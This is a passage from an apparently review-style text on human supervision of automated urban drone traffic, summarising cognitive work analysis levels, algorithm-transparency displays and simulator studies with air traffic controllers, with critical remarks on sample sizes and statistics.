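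Lundberg, Westin and colleagues (2018) began by asking experts how they would manage drones over a city. In one workshop, described in *Cognitive Work Analysis and Conceptual Designing for Unmanned Air Traffic Management*, participants placed 30 markers on a map but thought a person could realistically manage only two to five drones one by one. The paper also cites an American estimate that existing air traffic control methods could require 35 times the current workforce by 2020. This forecast concerned traffic that did not yet exist, so the exact multiple deserves little weight.

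The researchers offered the participants a few building blocks for organising denser traffic: volumes that keep drones in or out of an area, layers that separate them by height, tubes that carry them along fixed routes, and moving points that give each drone its own safety margin. One resulting design had five layers, with emergency services at the bottom and drone taxis at the top. The participants thought a large network of tubes would be too complex as the main way to organise traffic, but tubes could suit specific operations.

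### Six levels of control

Lundberg, Arvola and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive work analysis in the conceptual design of first-of-a-kind systems*, added a sixth level, the situation itself, above the five that ecological displays are based on. City drone traffic did not exist yet, so they first had to ask which situations a system would need to handle. Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators*, developed the six levels into a general framework. The top two levels cover why people act, the middle two what they do, and the bottom two how they do it.

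| Level | Question | Example from drone traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Framing | What kind of situation is this? | Drones from two delivery companies are getting in each other's way |
| 5. Goals | What should change? | No conflicts between the two companies above their depots |
| 4. Values | How much is enough, and at what cost? | How many conflicts to tolerate, or how much noise to accept for faster deliveries |
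| 3. Generic plans | What type of solution would work? | A geofence that admits only the depot's own drones |
| 2. Implementation | How does it apply here? | The geofence's exact position, or the height of one company's flights |
| 1. Physical | Where is each object, and what should it do? | One drone's position, or an instruction to turn it right |

The framing affects every level below it. A supervisor who thinks the problem is noise will choose different goals and probably different geofences from one who thinks the problem is conflicts.

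### Placing each decision on a level and in time

Lundberg and Johansson's notation, the Score, looks like a musical staff with six lines, one for each level. Time runs from left to right, and every perception, decision and action is a dot on one of the lines. A dot's level depends on what the information or control refers to, so a lever that balances two goals belongs on level 4, even though pulling it is a physical act.

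One of their examples is a tower controller clearing an aircraft to land:

1. The controller finds the aircraft's position and call sign on the radar (perception, level 1) and recognises that it is ready to land (decision, level 6).
2. The controller checks the wind (perception, level 1), decides whether it suits the planned landing (decision, level 3) and passes the information to the pilot (action, level 1).
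3. The controller looks along the runway (perceptions, level 1), decides that it is clear (decision, level 2), concludes that the aircraft can land (decision, level 6) and gives the clearance (action, level 3).

All the information is on level 1, so the controller has to work out everything above that level. A second example, a design concept for city drones, leaves the supervisor much less to work out. The supervisor sees congestion or noise on a heat map and sets a limit on it, and the software then lets fewer drones take off. Perception, decision and action are all on level 4. The supervisor can also overrule the software's refusals one drone at a time, which returns the work to level 1.

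Designers can use the gaps between the dots to find missing information. Without the heat map, the supervisor would have to estimate congestion from the movements of individual drones. A supervisor who doubts the heat map needs to see the drones and calculations behind it. Lundberg and Johansson therefore recommend showing the information on each level and how the levels are connected. When they published the framework, nobody had used it for a complete design project.

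### "The Computer in Brussels"

In *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic*, the group applied the six levels to a Swedish city. They first held a workshop with four people. Three worked with air traffic control, and the fourth handled incidents and airport equipment and flew drones as a hobby. The participants tried out geofences in a simulator and discussed what could go wrong. The researchers identified 19 problem situations in the workshop recording, with causes including football matches, fires, solar flares and rogue drones.

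The participants kept referring to "The Computer in Brussels", their name for central automation that they follow but do not control, probably because EUROCONTROL has its headquarters there. People don't necessarily mind obeying such a system. The Spanish planners in the TAPAS trials were content with an unexplained EUROCONTROL algorithm, but they could leave the goal to the algorithm because everyone agreed on what the goal was. Delivery companies, hospitals and residents may want different things from drone traffic over a city.

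The researchers then wrote scenarios about Sam, an imaginary controller who supervises the city's drones. In the main one, a delivery truck sends out 15 parcel drones, and the system automatically closes the surrounding airspace to other drones. Sam closes the airspace near a hospital for an ambulance helicopter, separates the drones of two delivery companies, and reserves the space above a football stadium for a television company, all without steering a drone.

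### Three minutes and 23 seconds

The researchers recreated the two delivery companies' traffic in the simulator, where the delivery services have to renegotiate their flight plans whenever the operator changes the airspace. In the written scenario, the drones were already getting in each other's way. The simulator could reveal these conflicts in advance, so the researchers moved the task to before take-off. They played the scenario several times themselves and analysed one recording, in which two services, A and B, fly from neighbouring depots.

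| Time | What the display showed | What the operator decided or did (level) |
|---|---|---|
| 0:09–0:16 | Delivery areas in light green, and green lines from each depot that crossed | Wanted few conflicts (5), added both services for inspection (3) and suspected that they would conflict (6) |
| 0:26–0:51 | Each service's speed, altitude and drones per minute. Both used the same altitudes | Became more suspicious (6) and started simulating each service (2) |
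| 1:02–1:36 | The traffic at full strength, using fast-forward, with crosses marking conflicts at the depots and where routes crossed | Wanted no conflicts between the services above the depots (5) and judged that there were enough conflicts to justify acting (4) |
| 1:47–2:08 | The traffic with geofences in place, again using fast-forward | Had added a geofence around each depot for its own drones only (3) and adjusted the positions (2) |
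| 2:13–2:22 | Remaining conflicts between the depots | Wanted none there either (5), judged whether to act again (4) and remembered the shared altitudes (6) |
| 2:40–3:23 | No conflicts, and no new ones using fast-forward | Had changed the altitude of service A (2) and decided that the problem was solved (6) |

The operator repeatedly judged the situation, changed something, looked at the effect and judged again. The researchers count four such rounds.

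The time of 3 minutes and 23 seconds is a poor guide to how long a working controller would take, because the researchers knew the simulator and the scenario, and the record contains no radio calls or other interruptions. They rate the simulator's realism as medium and have not tested the approach in real traffic.

### What the display left out

The researchers conclude that the display helped with levels 1 to 3 but showed nothing about levels 4 to 6. The record of the episode strongly supports this conclusion, since all 15 perceptions are on levels 2 and 3 and all ten decisions are on levels 4 to 6. The operator saw crosses on a map but had to decide without help how many were too many and whether conflicts were the right thing to worry about.

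The display also didn't show the solution's drawbacks. An operator would have had to guess whether the geofences forced some drones to fly further or the new altitude changed the noise on the ground.

The crosses strongly encouraged the operator to restrict traffic, but the display did not make it obvious how. The researchers warn that improving a display for one purpose can make another harder to notice. The aerial photograph behind the traffic was little use in this episode, so simplifying it would probably have made the conflicts clearer. Showing crowds or noise on the map would have made it busier but might have led the operator to see a different problem.

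In a second workshop, five people with air traffic control backgrounds discussed Sam's scenario by video. Their discussion showed that nobody had set a principle for which flights should have priority, and better graphics could not have supplied one. The participants also discussed how to measure the quality and safety of the airspace. People have to set a limit before a display can show how close traffic is to it.

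The group had earlier described what managing a city's drones would demand of people and automation together. *Human-In-The-Loop AI* (2019), based on simulations of two cities, discusses four abilities:

- discerning patterns in the traffic;
- recognising situations;
- predicting how they will develop;
- coping with airspace users who differ in how well they follow the rules.

In the delivery episode, the software predicted conflicts, fast-forward made the pattern visible, and the operator recognised the situation. The episode did not test the fourth ability, because both services complied with every change. Real drone operators may ignore a new geofence or learn about it too late.

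### Does giving up steering leave people freer?

The researchers deliberately gave Sam no control over individual drones. They argue that if she could steer every drone, she wouldn't have the time or attention to plan ahead or rethink the situation. The timings support this. At the 36 seconds per aircraft that the FAA once assumed, an operator could handle five or six aircraft in 3 minutes and 23 seconds. In the same time, the simulator's operator set rules for every drone that the two services would fly.

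The researchers define human autonomy as the freedom to reason without constraints from authority and preconceptions. They conclude that automating the steering can increase a controller's autonomy in this sense. Acting early also helps, because fewer options remain once the drones are flying. But the workshop participants pointed out that crewed aircraft are never exactly on time, so somebody always has to revise the plan.

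The argument is convincing about time but weaker about authority. The researchers acknowledge that rules and regulations would limit Sam on levels 4 to 6. That would leave her mainly with levels 2 and 3, where she chooses ready-made structures and fits them to the traffic. If she can neither steer the drones nor influence the goals, she is close to obeying the Computer in Brussels.

Sam would also have little control over a single drone that went outside its limits. The design relies on drone operators and their technology to prevent this. If they fail, she can move the other traffic away but cannot turn the drone herself.

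Software could take over even more of her work by placing the geofences, choosing the altitudes and testing the result. The researchers ask whether the Computer in Brussels could do this too. They worry that designers would keep optimising the program to remove conflicts without asking whether conflicts were the right problem. To regain some control, people would need to see how the program makes its decisions and have new ways to influence them.

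### The ambulance-helicopter problem

In the scenario, Sam hears on the radio that an ambulance helicopter is approaching the hospital. She sets up a temporary geofence and sends drones around it, clockwise in the lower layer and anticlockwise in the upper one. A participant in the second workshop asked what would happen if the helicopter landed somewhere else. The suggestions included a geofence that moved with the helicopter, a fixed temporary one, and a tube reserved for the flight.

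Controllers could not create a tube in the simulator because its designers had assumed free flight, in which drones choose their own routes outside restricted areas. A controller who decided that a tube was the best solution might have come close with a row of geofences, but drawing them would have taken time when a helicopter was already approaching.

*Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic* also argues that a system's concepts limit what people can imagine doing. The workshop only weakly supports this, because the participants did suggest tubes. It is much better evidence that people can have a workable idea but no way to carry it out. A supervisor therefore needs to know in advance which kinds of instruction the software accepts.

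The group also sketched a scenario in which an expert user builds reusable airspace components and tests new ways to structure the airspace. On a quiet day, this user could add tubes that would help with the next helicopter.

Even with tubes, the drones would need time to get out of the way, and the participants were unsure whether a person could react fast enough. If not, they concluded, someone would have to automate or delegate the task. The supervisor might then lose the ability to exempt a particular drone, such as one the police were using.

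### Which tasks would controllers hand over?

A supervisor who gives software a goal also has to predict what it will do when the situation changes. The group met this problem with crewed aircraft when it presented prototypes of a digital assistant to a small workshop, and two controllers tried them (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025, *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management*).

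In one prototype, the assistant offered to take charge of an aircraft and resolve its conflicts with three others. The controllers found this problematic because any of the other aircraft could request a new route, and the controllers did not know how the assistant would respond. The prototype displayed details of the conflict that they would already have known from working in the sector, but they wanted to know which factors the assistant would consider and how flexible it would be.

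The participants preferred a task they helped design. An aircraft flying from Norway to Poland may have to wait up to 30 minutes before it can take a direct route clear of a restricted area. The assistant would detect when the aircraft can take that route and open the controllers' existing conflict-checking tool. The controller would need about ten seconds to check the route for other traffic.

The controllers trusted the assistant to check for restricted areas but not for conflicts. Both checks are on level 2, but the first serves efficiency and the second serves safety, so the controllers may have been more cautious about safety. Lundberg and colleagues favour another explanation, that the controllers' trust depended on the familiar tools the assistant used. If they are right, people would have to learn to trust the basic functions before they trusted an assistant that used them. That would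 be harder in city drone traffic, where supervisors do not yet have familiar tools.

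## What does a person supervising automated drone routing need to see?

Zou and Borst studied what a screen should show someone supervising drone traffic near an airport, using the airspace around Rotterdam The Hague Airport as their example. In a survey and a later simulator experiment, participants mostly wanted to know how close each drone would come to crewed aircraft. When the software failed to find a route, they took more interest in how it had searched, but even then the simulator participants opened only part of the information that the survey participants had asked for.

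### Seven kinds of information about one route

Zou and Borst sort what a supervisor might want to know about a route proposed by software into seven categories. Their main example is a drone carrying medical supplies from a hospital in Rotterdam to one in Delft while an airliner is about to land. The software might turn the drone left to pass behind the airliner.

| Category | Question | Medical drone |
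|---|---|---|
| Solution | What is the route? | Turn left in 20 seconds, then right towards Delft |
| Purpose | Why this route? | To reach the hospital as quickly as possible without a conflict |
| Expected outcomes | What will happen? | The drone will pass 1.3 km from the airliner; on its old route it would have passed within 600 metres |
| Domain constraints | What limits any route? | At least 1 km from crewed aircraft; enough battery to reach Delft against the wind |
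| Explored solutions | What else did the software try? | Passing in front of the airliner, which brought the drone too close |
| Costs | How did the options compare? | A wider detour would have taken 8% longer |
| Computational process | How did the software search? | It began with the direct route and tried gradually longer ones |

Operational transparency includes the solution, purpose and expected outcomes, while engineering transparency includes the explored solutions, costs and computational process. Domain constraints belong to both, because the supervisor can tell from the battery limit whether a route is possible and why the software searched no further out. The categories also help explain why earlier projects built such different displays. MAHALO concentrated on constraints, TAPAS on outcomes and ARTIMATION on the solutions an algorithm had explored.

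The Delft researchers draw the battery limit on the map as the drone's "manoeuvring space", so the supervisor can compare it directly with a route. In still air, a drone can detour through a point x only if

|x − drone| + |x − destination| ≤ R

where R is the distance that its battery allows. The points that satisfy this condition form an ellipse. If the drone has 10 km left to fly and enough battery for 12.5 km, it can go up to 3.75 km to either side halfway along. If it has enough for only 10.4 km, it can go just 1.4 km to either side. Losing a sixth of its range has removed more than half of its room to detour, which a supervisor would hardly guess from a battery percentage.

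### What controllers and drone experts asked for

Zou and Borst turned the seven categories into 20 pieces of information and asked 24 people how useful each would be. Twelve were licensed air traffic controllers and twelve were drone experts, such as pilots and engineers. They came from Europe and China. The questionnaire described three situations:

- In the simple scenario, the medical drone had to avoid one landing aircraft.
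- In the failure scenario, the software could not find the drone a route.
- In the complex scenario, several drones with different missions had to cross the area.

Participants first rated written descriptions on a five-point scale, then rated pictures of possible displays for the simple and complex scenarios.

Controllers and drone experts both rated operational information as more useful than engineering information. The effect sizes were 0.897 and 0.909, respectively, on a measure that would reach 1 if everyone with a preference had leaned the same way. The measure reflects how consistent the preference was, not how large the gap in ratings was. One controller wanted to know why the software had chosen a route and what its disadvantages were, but added, "I don't think how it finds this route is useful".

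Engineering information received higher ratings when the routing failed. Some participants wanted anything that would help them understand the failure, especially the limits on the drone. The statistical support for this increase in ratings is weaker than for the general preference. In the ratings of written descriptions, only the controllers' answers differed significantly between conditions. They rated engineering information significantly higher in the failure scenario than in the complex one, but not significantly higher than in the simple one. Zou and Borst left the failure scenario out of the second round to keep the questionnaire short, so participants did not rate the pictures for that scenario.

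Participants in Zou and Borst's study wanted less information in the complex scenario because they worried about having too much. Zou and Borst point out that supervisors may need more help in that scenario, since more drones mean more possible conflicts. They recommend training supervisors to find the relevant information quickly.

The comments on individual items were often more useful than the averages:

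- Several participants saw little point in knowing what would have happened on the drone's old route. Zou and Borst suggest showing the outcome of flying straight to the destination instead, which would explain the detour and also reveal when the drone could end it.
- Drone experts liked to see the probability that a drone would come too close to another aircraft. A controller objected that "ATC does not control considering probability", and another said they would simply increase the separation.
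- Wind was generally the lowest-rated constraint. Zou and Borst think its effect on where a drone can fly would be more useful than the wind itself.

The researchers also asked participants to group the 20 items without telling them about the taxonomy. Both professions produced almost the same three groups, which roughly covered expected outcomes, the solution with its constraints, and the software's internal workings. Zou and Borst take this as support for their taxonomy, and it mostly is. But participants grouped the system's goals with its cost calculations under internal workings, while the taxonomy treats purpose as operational. A designer who followed the participants' grouping and hid all the internal workings would also hide the reason for the route.

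### Could one display suit everyone?

Zou and Borst's *Investigating Transparency Needs for Supervising Unmanned Air Traffic Management Systems* found no significant difference between controllers and drone experts in the kinds of information they wanted. Based on the written descriptions alone, the paper suggested that a "one-size-fits-all" solution would be possible.

A study of 24 people is too small to show that one display is enough. With 12 people in each group, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations. If ratings within each group had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the group averages would have to differ by almost a full point on a five-point scale. Smaller differences could easily matter in daily work. Researchers would have to decide how large a difference would matter and then collect enough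 ratings to rule it out.

Two professions with similar average ratings can still differ in how much their members agree. Controllers gave more extreme ratings than drone experts and disagreed more among themselves, so a display that suited the average controller might suit few of them. More than a quarter of controllers never wanted to see the algorithm's inner workings. Controllers also tended to prefer opening information by clicking on an aircraft, while drone experts preferred a general switch or automatic display.

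The survey supports giving both professions access to the same information and letting each person choose what to display. Respondents were all asked to imagine the same job, which is probably one reason their answers were alike.

### Does seeing more of an algorithm help people understand it?

The survey measured what people thought would be useful. Zou (2025), in *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, tested whether showing more of a route-planning algorithm actually helps people understand it. He divided the information into six levels, each of which adds to the one before:

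- Level 0 shows only the final route.
- Level 1 adds the area in which the algorithm may search.
- Level 2 adds the grid or set of points into which the algorithm divides that area.
- Level 3 adds the points it explored and the cost of going through them.
- Level 4 adds the search tree, which is made up of all the partial routes the algorithm tried.
- Level 5 adds an animation of the search.

Zou tested Levels 1 to 5, dropping Level 0 after people in trial runs could not finish in time. The 40 participants were staff and students at Delft who had no detailed knowledge of route-planning algorithms. Half studied Theta*, which searches a grid but joins points with a straight line wherever no obstacle is in the way. The other half studied Informed RRT*, which grows a tree of routes towards randomly chosen points. Once it has found a route, it searches for a shorter one only inside an ellipse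 like the one for battery range, where R is now the length of the best route so far.

Participants could add and remove obstacles to see how the route changed. At each level they answered the same eight questions about the algorithm and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| | Theta* | Informed RRT* |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers at Level 1 | 32% | 47% |
| Correct answers at Level 5 | 54% | 63% |
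| Average confidence at Level 1 | 59 | 57 |
| Average confidence at Level 5 | 75 | 73 |

Understanding improved significantly between the lowest and highest levels for both algorithms. But as in Berning's experiment with route displays, some of the gain may have come from repeating the questions.

### When more information caused confusion

The averages don't show some clear setbacks. On a question about what kind of points Theta* explores, six of the 20 participants answered correctly at Level 3, but only one did at Level 4, after the search tree had appeared. Several changed a correct answer to a wrong one. The display marked each explored point by colouring a whole grid square, and Zou thinks this led people to believe that the algorithm explored the entire square.

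The results for Informed RRT* were similar. Twelve people correctly answered a question about its search tree at Level 1, before they had seen the tree. The number fell to eight at Level 2 and seven at Level 3, then rose to 15 when the tree was shown. Some participants had assumed that the random points on the screen were the places the algorithm had explored, and they were confused at Level 3 when many of the random points did not match the explored ones. Partial information may therefore be worse than either a simple picture or a full one.

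People became more confident with each level, whether their answers were right or wrong. This matters more for a supervisor than for a student, because a supervisor who misunderstands an algorithm but feels sure about it may not check the route.

Zou had expected the random algorithm, Informed RRT*, to be harder to understand, but people who studied it did significantly better. He suggests that its strategy was easy to see, because it produced a different route each time and its tree visibly spread in all directions. The questions may also have favoured it. Almost a third of the difference in correct answers came from one question, whether the algorithm always finds the shortest path. People could run Informed RRT* twice and see that it does not, while Theta* always gives the same route, which looks very close to the shortest.

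Zou concludes that the search tree is a good compromise between aiding understanding and keeping the display simple, and that designers could probably leave out Levels 2 and 3 as separate steps. In his tests, extracting every search tree while the algorithm was running could slow it considerably, so he recommends that real-time systems record only the necessary data and draw the tree afterwards.

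### Supervising drones in real time

In his final experiment, Zou had people manage moving traffic around Rotterdam airport. The 16 participants were again staff and students at Delft, this time with a background in drones or UTM, and none was a professional controller. Zou argues that controllers' training would not have prepared them for the large speed differences between drones and crewed aircraft. Even so, the results do not show how professional controllers would use the display.

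After ten training runs, each participant completed eight measured five-minute runs. The simple runs had three crewed aircraft and eight drones. The complex runs had four crewed aircraft, including an emergency helicopter, and 16 drones. In half of the runs, the software failed to find a route for one drone. Participants had to keep drones at least 1 km horizontally from crewed aircraft and complete the drones' deliveries with little delay. They could leave drones to the software, take over a drone and give it a heading, order it to land, or close part of the airspace with geofences.

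Everyone used two routing algorithms, one after the other. Zeta*-SIPP searches a grid, checking the direct route first and widening its search until it finds the quickest conflict-free route. Informed RRT* searches at random for any safe route, then tries to improve it. Zou adapted Informed RRT* to avoid moving aircraft and limited its search so that both algorithms would fail for the same drones.

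Eight buttons controlled the information on the map:

- details of each waypoint, such as arrival time and remaining battery;
- the CPA with crewed aircraft on the drone's planned route;
- the CPA if the drone flew straight to its destination;
- the grid for drawing geofences;
- the wind;
- the drone's manoeuvring space;
- the space the algorithm had explored;
- the search process, step by step.

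### Safety and the limits of intervention

In 128 runs, drones came too close to crewed aircraft only once. The participant in that run wanted the drone to complete its delivery and would not order it to land. When the routing failed in simple traffic, 15 of the 16 participants solved the problem with each routing algorithm. In complex traffic, 11 solved it with Zeta*-SIPP and 12 with Informed RRT*. Those who did not solve it still kept the aircraft apart.

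When the software worked, intervening did not reliably reduce delays. Some participants accepted longer flights to keep aircraft farther apart. About 30% took no control action in the normal runs because they judged the software's routes safe.

These results show that people could supervise the traffic with this display, but not that the information improved safety. Every participant had all eight buttons, so there was no comparison group with less information. The software also kept most drones safe by itself.

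### What supervisors looked at

The most useful information was the CPA on the drone's planned route. The display marked it with an orange cross, which turned red if the predicted distance was less than 1 km. Participants kept this information on the screen significantly longer than waypoint details, the manoeuvring space or the explored space. They could also click on a cross for the exact distance and time, and all 16 did this more often for the planned route than for the direct one. They used the direct route's CPA mainly to check whether a drone could safely fly straight to its destination.

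Display time is an imperfect measure of use, because many participants switched on the CPA crosses at the start and left them on. The clicks and the participants' own ratings make the result more convincing. It also makes sense given the aircraft's speeds. An airliner approaching at 140 knots covers a kilometre in about 14 seconds, while a drone flying at 15 metres per second needs 67. People find it hard to judge by eye where two aircraft with such different speeds will be closest, especially in wind, but software can calculate it easily.

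Participants used other information only briefly or not at all. They tended to glance at the wind display before changing a drone's course and then switch it off, because its arrows and moving particles cluttered the map. They opened the step-by-step search process in 6% of runs. They used geofences in 8%, so the grid for drawing them was of little use in this experiment, though it might matter much more with hundreds of drones.

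### What they consulted after a failure

When the software could not route a drone, participants looked more often at the drone's manoeuvring space, which showed how far they could steer it before its battery ran out, and at the space the algorithm had already explored. With Informed RRT*, the explored space sometimes gave a hint of what to do next. In one failure, a headwind had kept every branch to the left from getting past the crewed aircraft's path, so a supervisor could reasonably try the right first. One participant said that the algorithm "gave me more intuition on where to look for feasible solutions".

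Such a hint does not prove that a direction is safe, so the supervisor still has to check the CPA on any new heading. Because Informed RRT* stopped after 200 random points or 150 branch points, an empty area might contain a good route that it had not reached.

A failure puzzled some participants until they noticed that a new aircraft had appeared and its path crossed the drone's. Messages in the corner of the screen had reported changes in traffic, but participants often overlooked them because they were watching the map. Zou concludes that highlighting the change on the map may explain a failure better than giving details of the search. In the medical drone example, the most useful explanation might be a bright outline around the airliner that has just entered the area.

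Participants also needed help deciding what to do. In the complex failures, some took control of the drone, handed it back hoping for a new route, and took over again when the software failed again. Zou suggests that the software keep looking for a route and notify the supervisor when it finds one. One participant wanted a preview of the software's plan, "because sometimes I switched back to the UTM but then regretted it". Such a preview would work like a controller's trial plan, though it might slow the supervisor's response.

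### Did the choice of algorithm affect the workload?

Participants rated their workload after every run on a standard questionnaire covering mental and physical demands, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Workload rose as the scenarios became harder. It was generally lower with Informed RRT*, but the difference was statistically significant only in the complex failures (p = 0.044). Since Zou compared the algorithms in four scenarios, one result this close to the usual threshold of 0.05 could well be due to chance.

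Ten participants preferred Informed RRT* and six preferred Zeta*-SIPP, a split that could easily arise by chance. Those who liked Zeta*-SIPP valued its optimal routes and disliked the randomness of Informed RRT*. Frustration was generally higher with Informed RRT*, even though overall workload was lower. Zou suggests using Zeta*-SIPP by default and letting the supervisor switch to Informed RRT* for ideas when Zeta*-SIPP fails.

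Participants considered the display acceptable in 116 of 128 runs. Most of the complaints came from runs with complex failures, where some participants felt the available information did not help them enough to solve the problem.

### Did people use what they had asked for?

The survey and the simulator agree on what matters most, but they differ on how much people need when the software fails.

| Information | What people in the survey wanted | What people in the simulator did |
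|---|---|---|
| CPA on the planned route | Rated it among the most useful items | Used it more than anything else |
| The algorithm's workings in normal traffic | Rated them less useful | Rarely opened them |
| The algorithm's workings after a failure | Wanted access to almost everything | Looked at the explored space but hardly ever at the search process |
| Information in busy traffic | Wanted less, to avoid overload | Showed no significant change in use unless the routing also failed |

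The survey and the simulator had different participants. Half of the survey respondents were controllers, while the simulator participants knew drones well and had practised with both algorithms. Practice may have reduced their need to see the search process, since they already knew roughly how it worked. Still, time pressure is the most likely explanation. People answering a questionnaire can easily ask for everything, but a supervisor with a drone approaching an airliner has to choose which information to look at.

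The simulator results support showing the closest point of approach (CPA) at all times and offering constraints and the explored space on request. Zou thinks the search process is better suited to training and to reviewing incidents afterwards. In his design, supervisors used buttons to choose what to display, which avoids sudden changes on the screen. A system could instead open the relevant information automatically in an emergency, as some survey participants wanted, but Zou has not tested this.

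### Should the software speak?

Everything on the Delft display competed for the supervisor's eyes, which may be why people missed the written messages. Bogg (2022), in *Improving Human Autonomy Teaming Efficacy Through a Voice Communication Interface*, a thesis from Coventry University in England, investigated whether speech would work better. He treated the automation as a team member and adapted the way airline crews talk to each other. He then ran three experiments on simplified traffic-control simulators:

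1. The software gave its messages either aloud or as text. Bogg compared the two at four levels of automation, from manual control to supervision.
2. The participants spoke to the software. Bogg named this study after *shisa kanko*, the Japanese railway practice in which staff point at signals and call out what they see.
3. In simulated drone traffic management, the software's spoken messages also included its reasoning.

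Bogg reports that spoken messages could improve people's performance, decisions and sense of working as a team with the software. But a human voice made people more willing to follow the software's recommendations, which is dangerous if a recommendation is wrong. When the spoken messages included reasons, people did not trust the software too much or behave unsafely.

The results on situation awareness were less clear. Bogg measured it partly by stopping the simulation and asking people about the traffic, which is a common method. The scores were unusually low even when people performed well and made good decisions. He concludes that the method, and perhaps the theory behind it, is at fault, and that the quality of people's decisions is a better measure. He may be right, but people can also make good decisions by following good advice without understanding the situation. Simulation runs with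 wrong advice would help show whether people understood the situation or only followed the advice.

Bogg's findings support the Delft researchers' view that supervisors need to see more than a route, but they qualify the conclusion that reasons can usually stay hidden. Participants in the Delft simulator rarely looked at the algorithm's workings in normal traffic, but Zou did not test whether they would notice a plausible route that was wrong. The failures in Zou's study were obvious because the software reported that it had found no route. If Bogg is right, a short reason with each recommendation may protect people when they see no need to ask for one.

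For the medical drone, the software could say aloud that the drone is turning left to pass behind landing traffic, without describing the search that produced the route. The supervisor could check that reason against the map without looking away to read a message. In Zou's complex scenarios, the software rerouted four drones in five minutes, so its messages would be more than a minute apart on average. With hundreds of drones, the messages would soon overlap, so the software would have to speak only about failures and drones that might come close to crewed aircraft.

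## Can tower controllers supervise drone traffic alongside crewed aircraft?

The participants in Zou's simulator managed only drones. A tower controller also has to handle airliners, light aircraft and ambulance helicopters, and European rules make air traffic control responsible for closing airspace to drones when those aircraft need it. In simulations, controllers usually noticed conflicts between drones and crewed aircraft in good time but did not always resolve them. Closing whole areas early and leaving the drones to the software seemed safest, but most controllers tried to steer drones one at a time.

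### How controllers open and close airspace to drones

Under dynamic airspace reconfiguration, controllers manage crewed aircraft, automated UTM software manages drones, and the two never use the same airspace at the same time. A controller moves the boundary between them as traffic changes. The legal basis is European Union Implementing Regulations 2021/664 and 2021/665. Regulation 2021/665 requires air traffic control units to limit the area open to drones when crewed traffic changes at short notice, and to notify the companies that provide drone traffic services.

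The regulations do not specify which controller should do this, or with what tools, according to Janisch (2026), in *Human Interactions with Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, a dissertation from Delft. Janisch gives the task to the tower controller, because drones and crewed aircraft are most likely to meet near a runway. Suppose a light aircraft is approaching Rotterdam The Hague Airport:

1. The UTM software shows the controller where the drones are and where they plan to fly.
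2. The controller sees that two drones will cross the aircraft's route and closes that area.
3. The software turns the closure into a geofence and reroutes the drones it affects. A drone already inside must leave or land.
4. The software shows the controller the new routes.
5. The controller reopens the area once the aircraft has landed.

Controllers have to tell the software what they intend and predict how it will respond. The response can differ from drone to drone. A drone carrying medical supplies between hospitals can often fly around a closed area, but one inspecting a railway has to stay close to the track, so the same closure may force it to land.

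Official guidance on the rules proposes warning drone traffic about ten minutes before a change. Janisch's simulations tested whether controllers could use the same method with much less notice.

| | First simulation | Second simulation | Third simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed controllers | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| Airport | Rotterdam | Valencia | Rotterdam |
| Length of each run | 5 minutes | 75 minutes | 15 minutes |
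| Could they direct crewed aircraft? | No | Yes | No |
| Tools for managing drones | Geofences | Geofences; commands to reroute, orbit or land | Geofences; commands to loiter, divert to a landing site or land |
| Help with finding conflicts | None | Alert when a drone was about to enter closed airspace | Predicted conflicts marked on the map |
| Losses of separation | 9 | Not reported | 17 |

### First simulation: geofences alone

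The nine controllers, five of whom worked in towers, took part from home through a web browser. They had to keep drones at least 600 metres horizontally from crewed aircraft while delaying the drones as little as possible. They could close or reopen each square of a grid on the map by clicking it. The display followed the principles of ecological interface design, so selecting a drone showed how far its battery would let it detour.

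Janisch intended the geofences to protect airspace that crewed aircraft needed, but most controllers used them to steer drones. They closed squares in front of a drone to push it behind a landing aircraft, much as en-route controllers turn a slow aircraft behind a faster one. Some closed all the squares around a drone to make it circle, because they knew its route would soon be clear. Otherwise, the software would have sent the drone on a long detour, because it treated every closure as indefinite.

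This did not work reliably. The software sometimes chose a different detour from the one the controller intended. Closing a square to one drone also closed it to all the others, and in some cases a second drone changed course and came into conflict with another crewed aircraft. More than half of the nine losses of separation involved ambulance helicopters, whose routes are harder to predict.

Smaller squares did not help much. Each controller used squares of one nautical mile in half of the runs and one kilometre in the other half. With the smaller squares, drones were closer to crewed aircraft on average and did not consistently reach their destinations sooner. Most controllers had not noticed the difference. When asked, they preferred the larger squares because those required fewer clicks.

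The controllers said they would have liked to tell individual drones to wait, but that directing drones this way might not be sustainable alongside their normal work.

### Second simulation: steering drones or closing areas

The second simulation addressed both points. It was part of AURA, a European research project on how air traffic control and U-space should work together. Over five days in Madrid, two licensed controllers who were not working in a tower at the time took turns as tower controller. The tower controller directed crewed aircraft by voice and also sorted flight strips, to imitate the time a controller spends looking out of the window. Each run had between 20 and 34 crewed aircraft and about 185 drones. The geofences now followed the usual flight routes, and two corridors let urgent drones cross close to the runway.

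Janisch identified two strategies, and both controllers used both of them:

- **Active control** means steering particular drones. For example, a controller would close a corridor and tell an approaching drone to orbit until it reopened, so that the software did not plan a long way around.
- **Passive control** means closing an area before a crewed aircraft arrives and leaving the software to move the drones. The controllers called this "activate and forget".

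The controllers steered drones more when crewed traffic was light and closed areas more when it was heavy. They felt more comfortable closing areas, the passive form of control, because it took less effort, but they had to do it at the right time. If they closed an area too late, they had to order drones out of it one by one. One controller said it was easy to forget about the drones when there were many crewed aircraft.

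Most of the geofences were never used. The drones stayed below 120 metres, and crewed aircraft usually flew higher, except near the runway and at hospital helipads. A controller may therefore have to watch an area much smaller than the whole control zone.

The direct commands also tempted the controllers to micromanage drones. The software took a few seconds to plan a new route, and a controller could reroute the drone by hand in less time. The controllers sometimes did this, and they recommended giving controllers only the tools they need. Because the simulation had two participants, it could show which strategies they used but not how common or safe those strategies are.

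### Third simulation: conflicts found but not resolved

Eight of the ten controllers in the third simulation had worked in a tower. Each run had five crewed aircraft and 20 to 22 drones. The minimum horizontal distance was now 1,000 metres, but half of the controllers could instead use a vertical distance of 500 feet. Having this option had no significant effect on safety or delays.

A new tool marked a grid square red if a drone and a crewed aircraft would be there at the same time. Clicking the square showed which aircraft were involved. The software did not resolve these conflicts, because Janisch wanted to see how controllers would do it.

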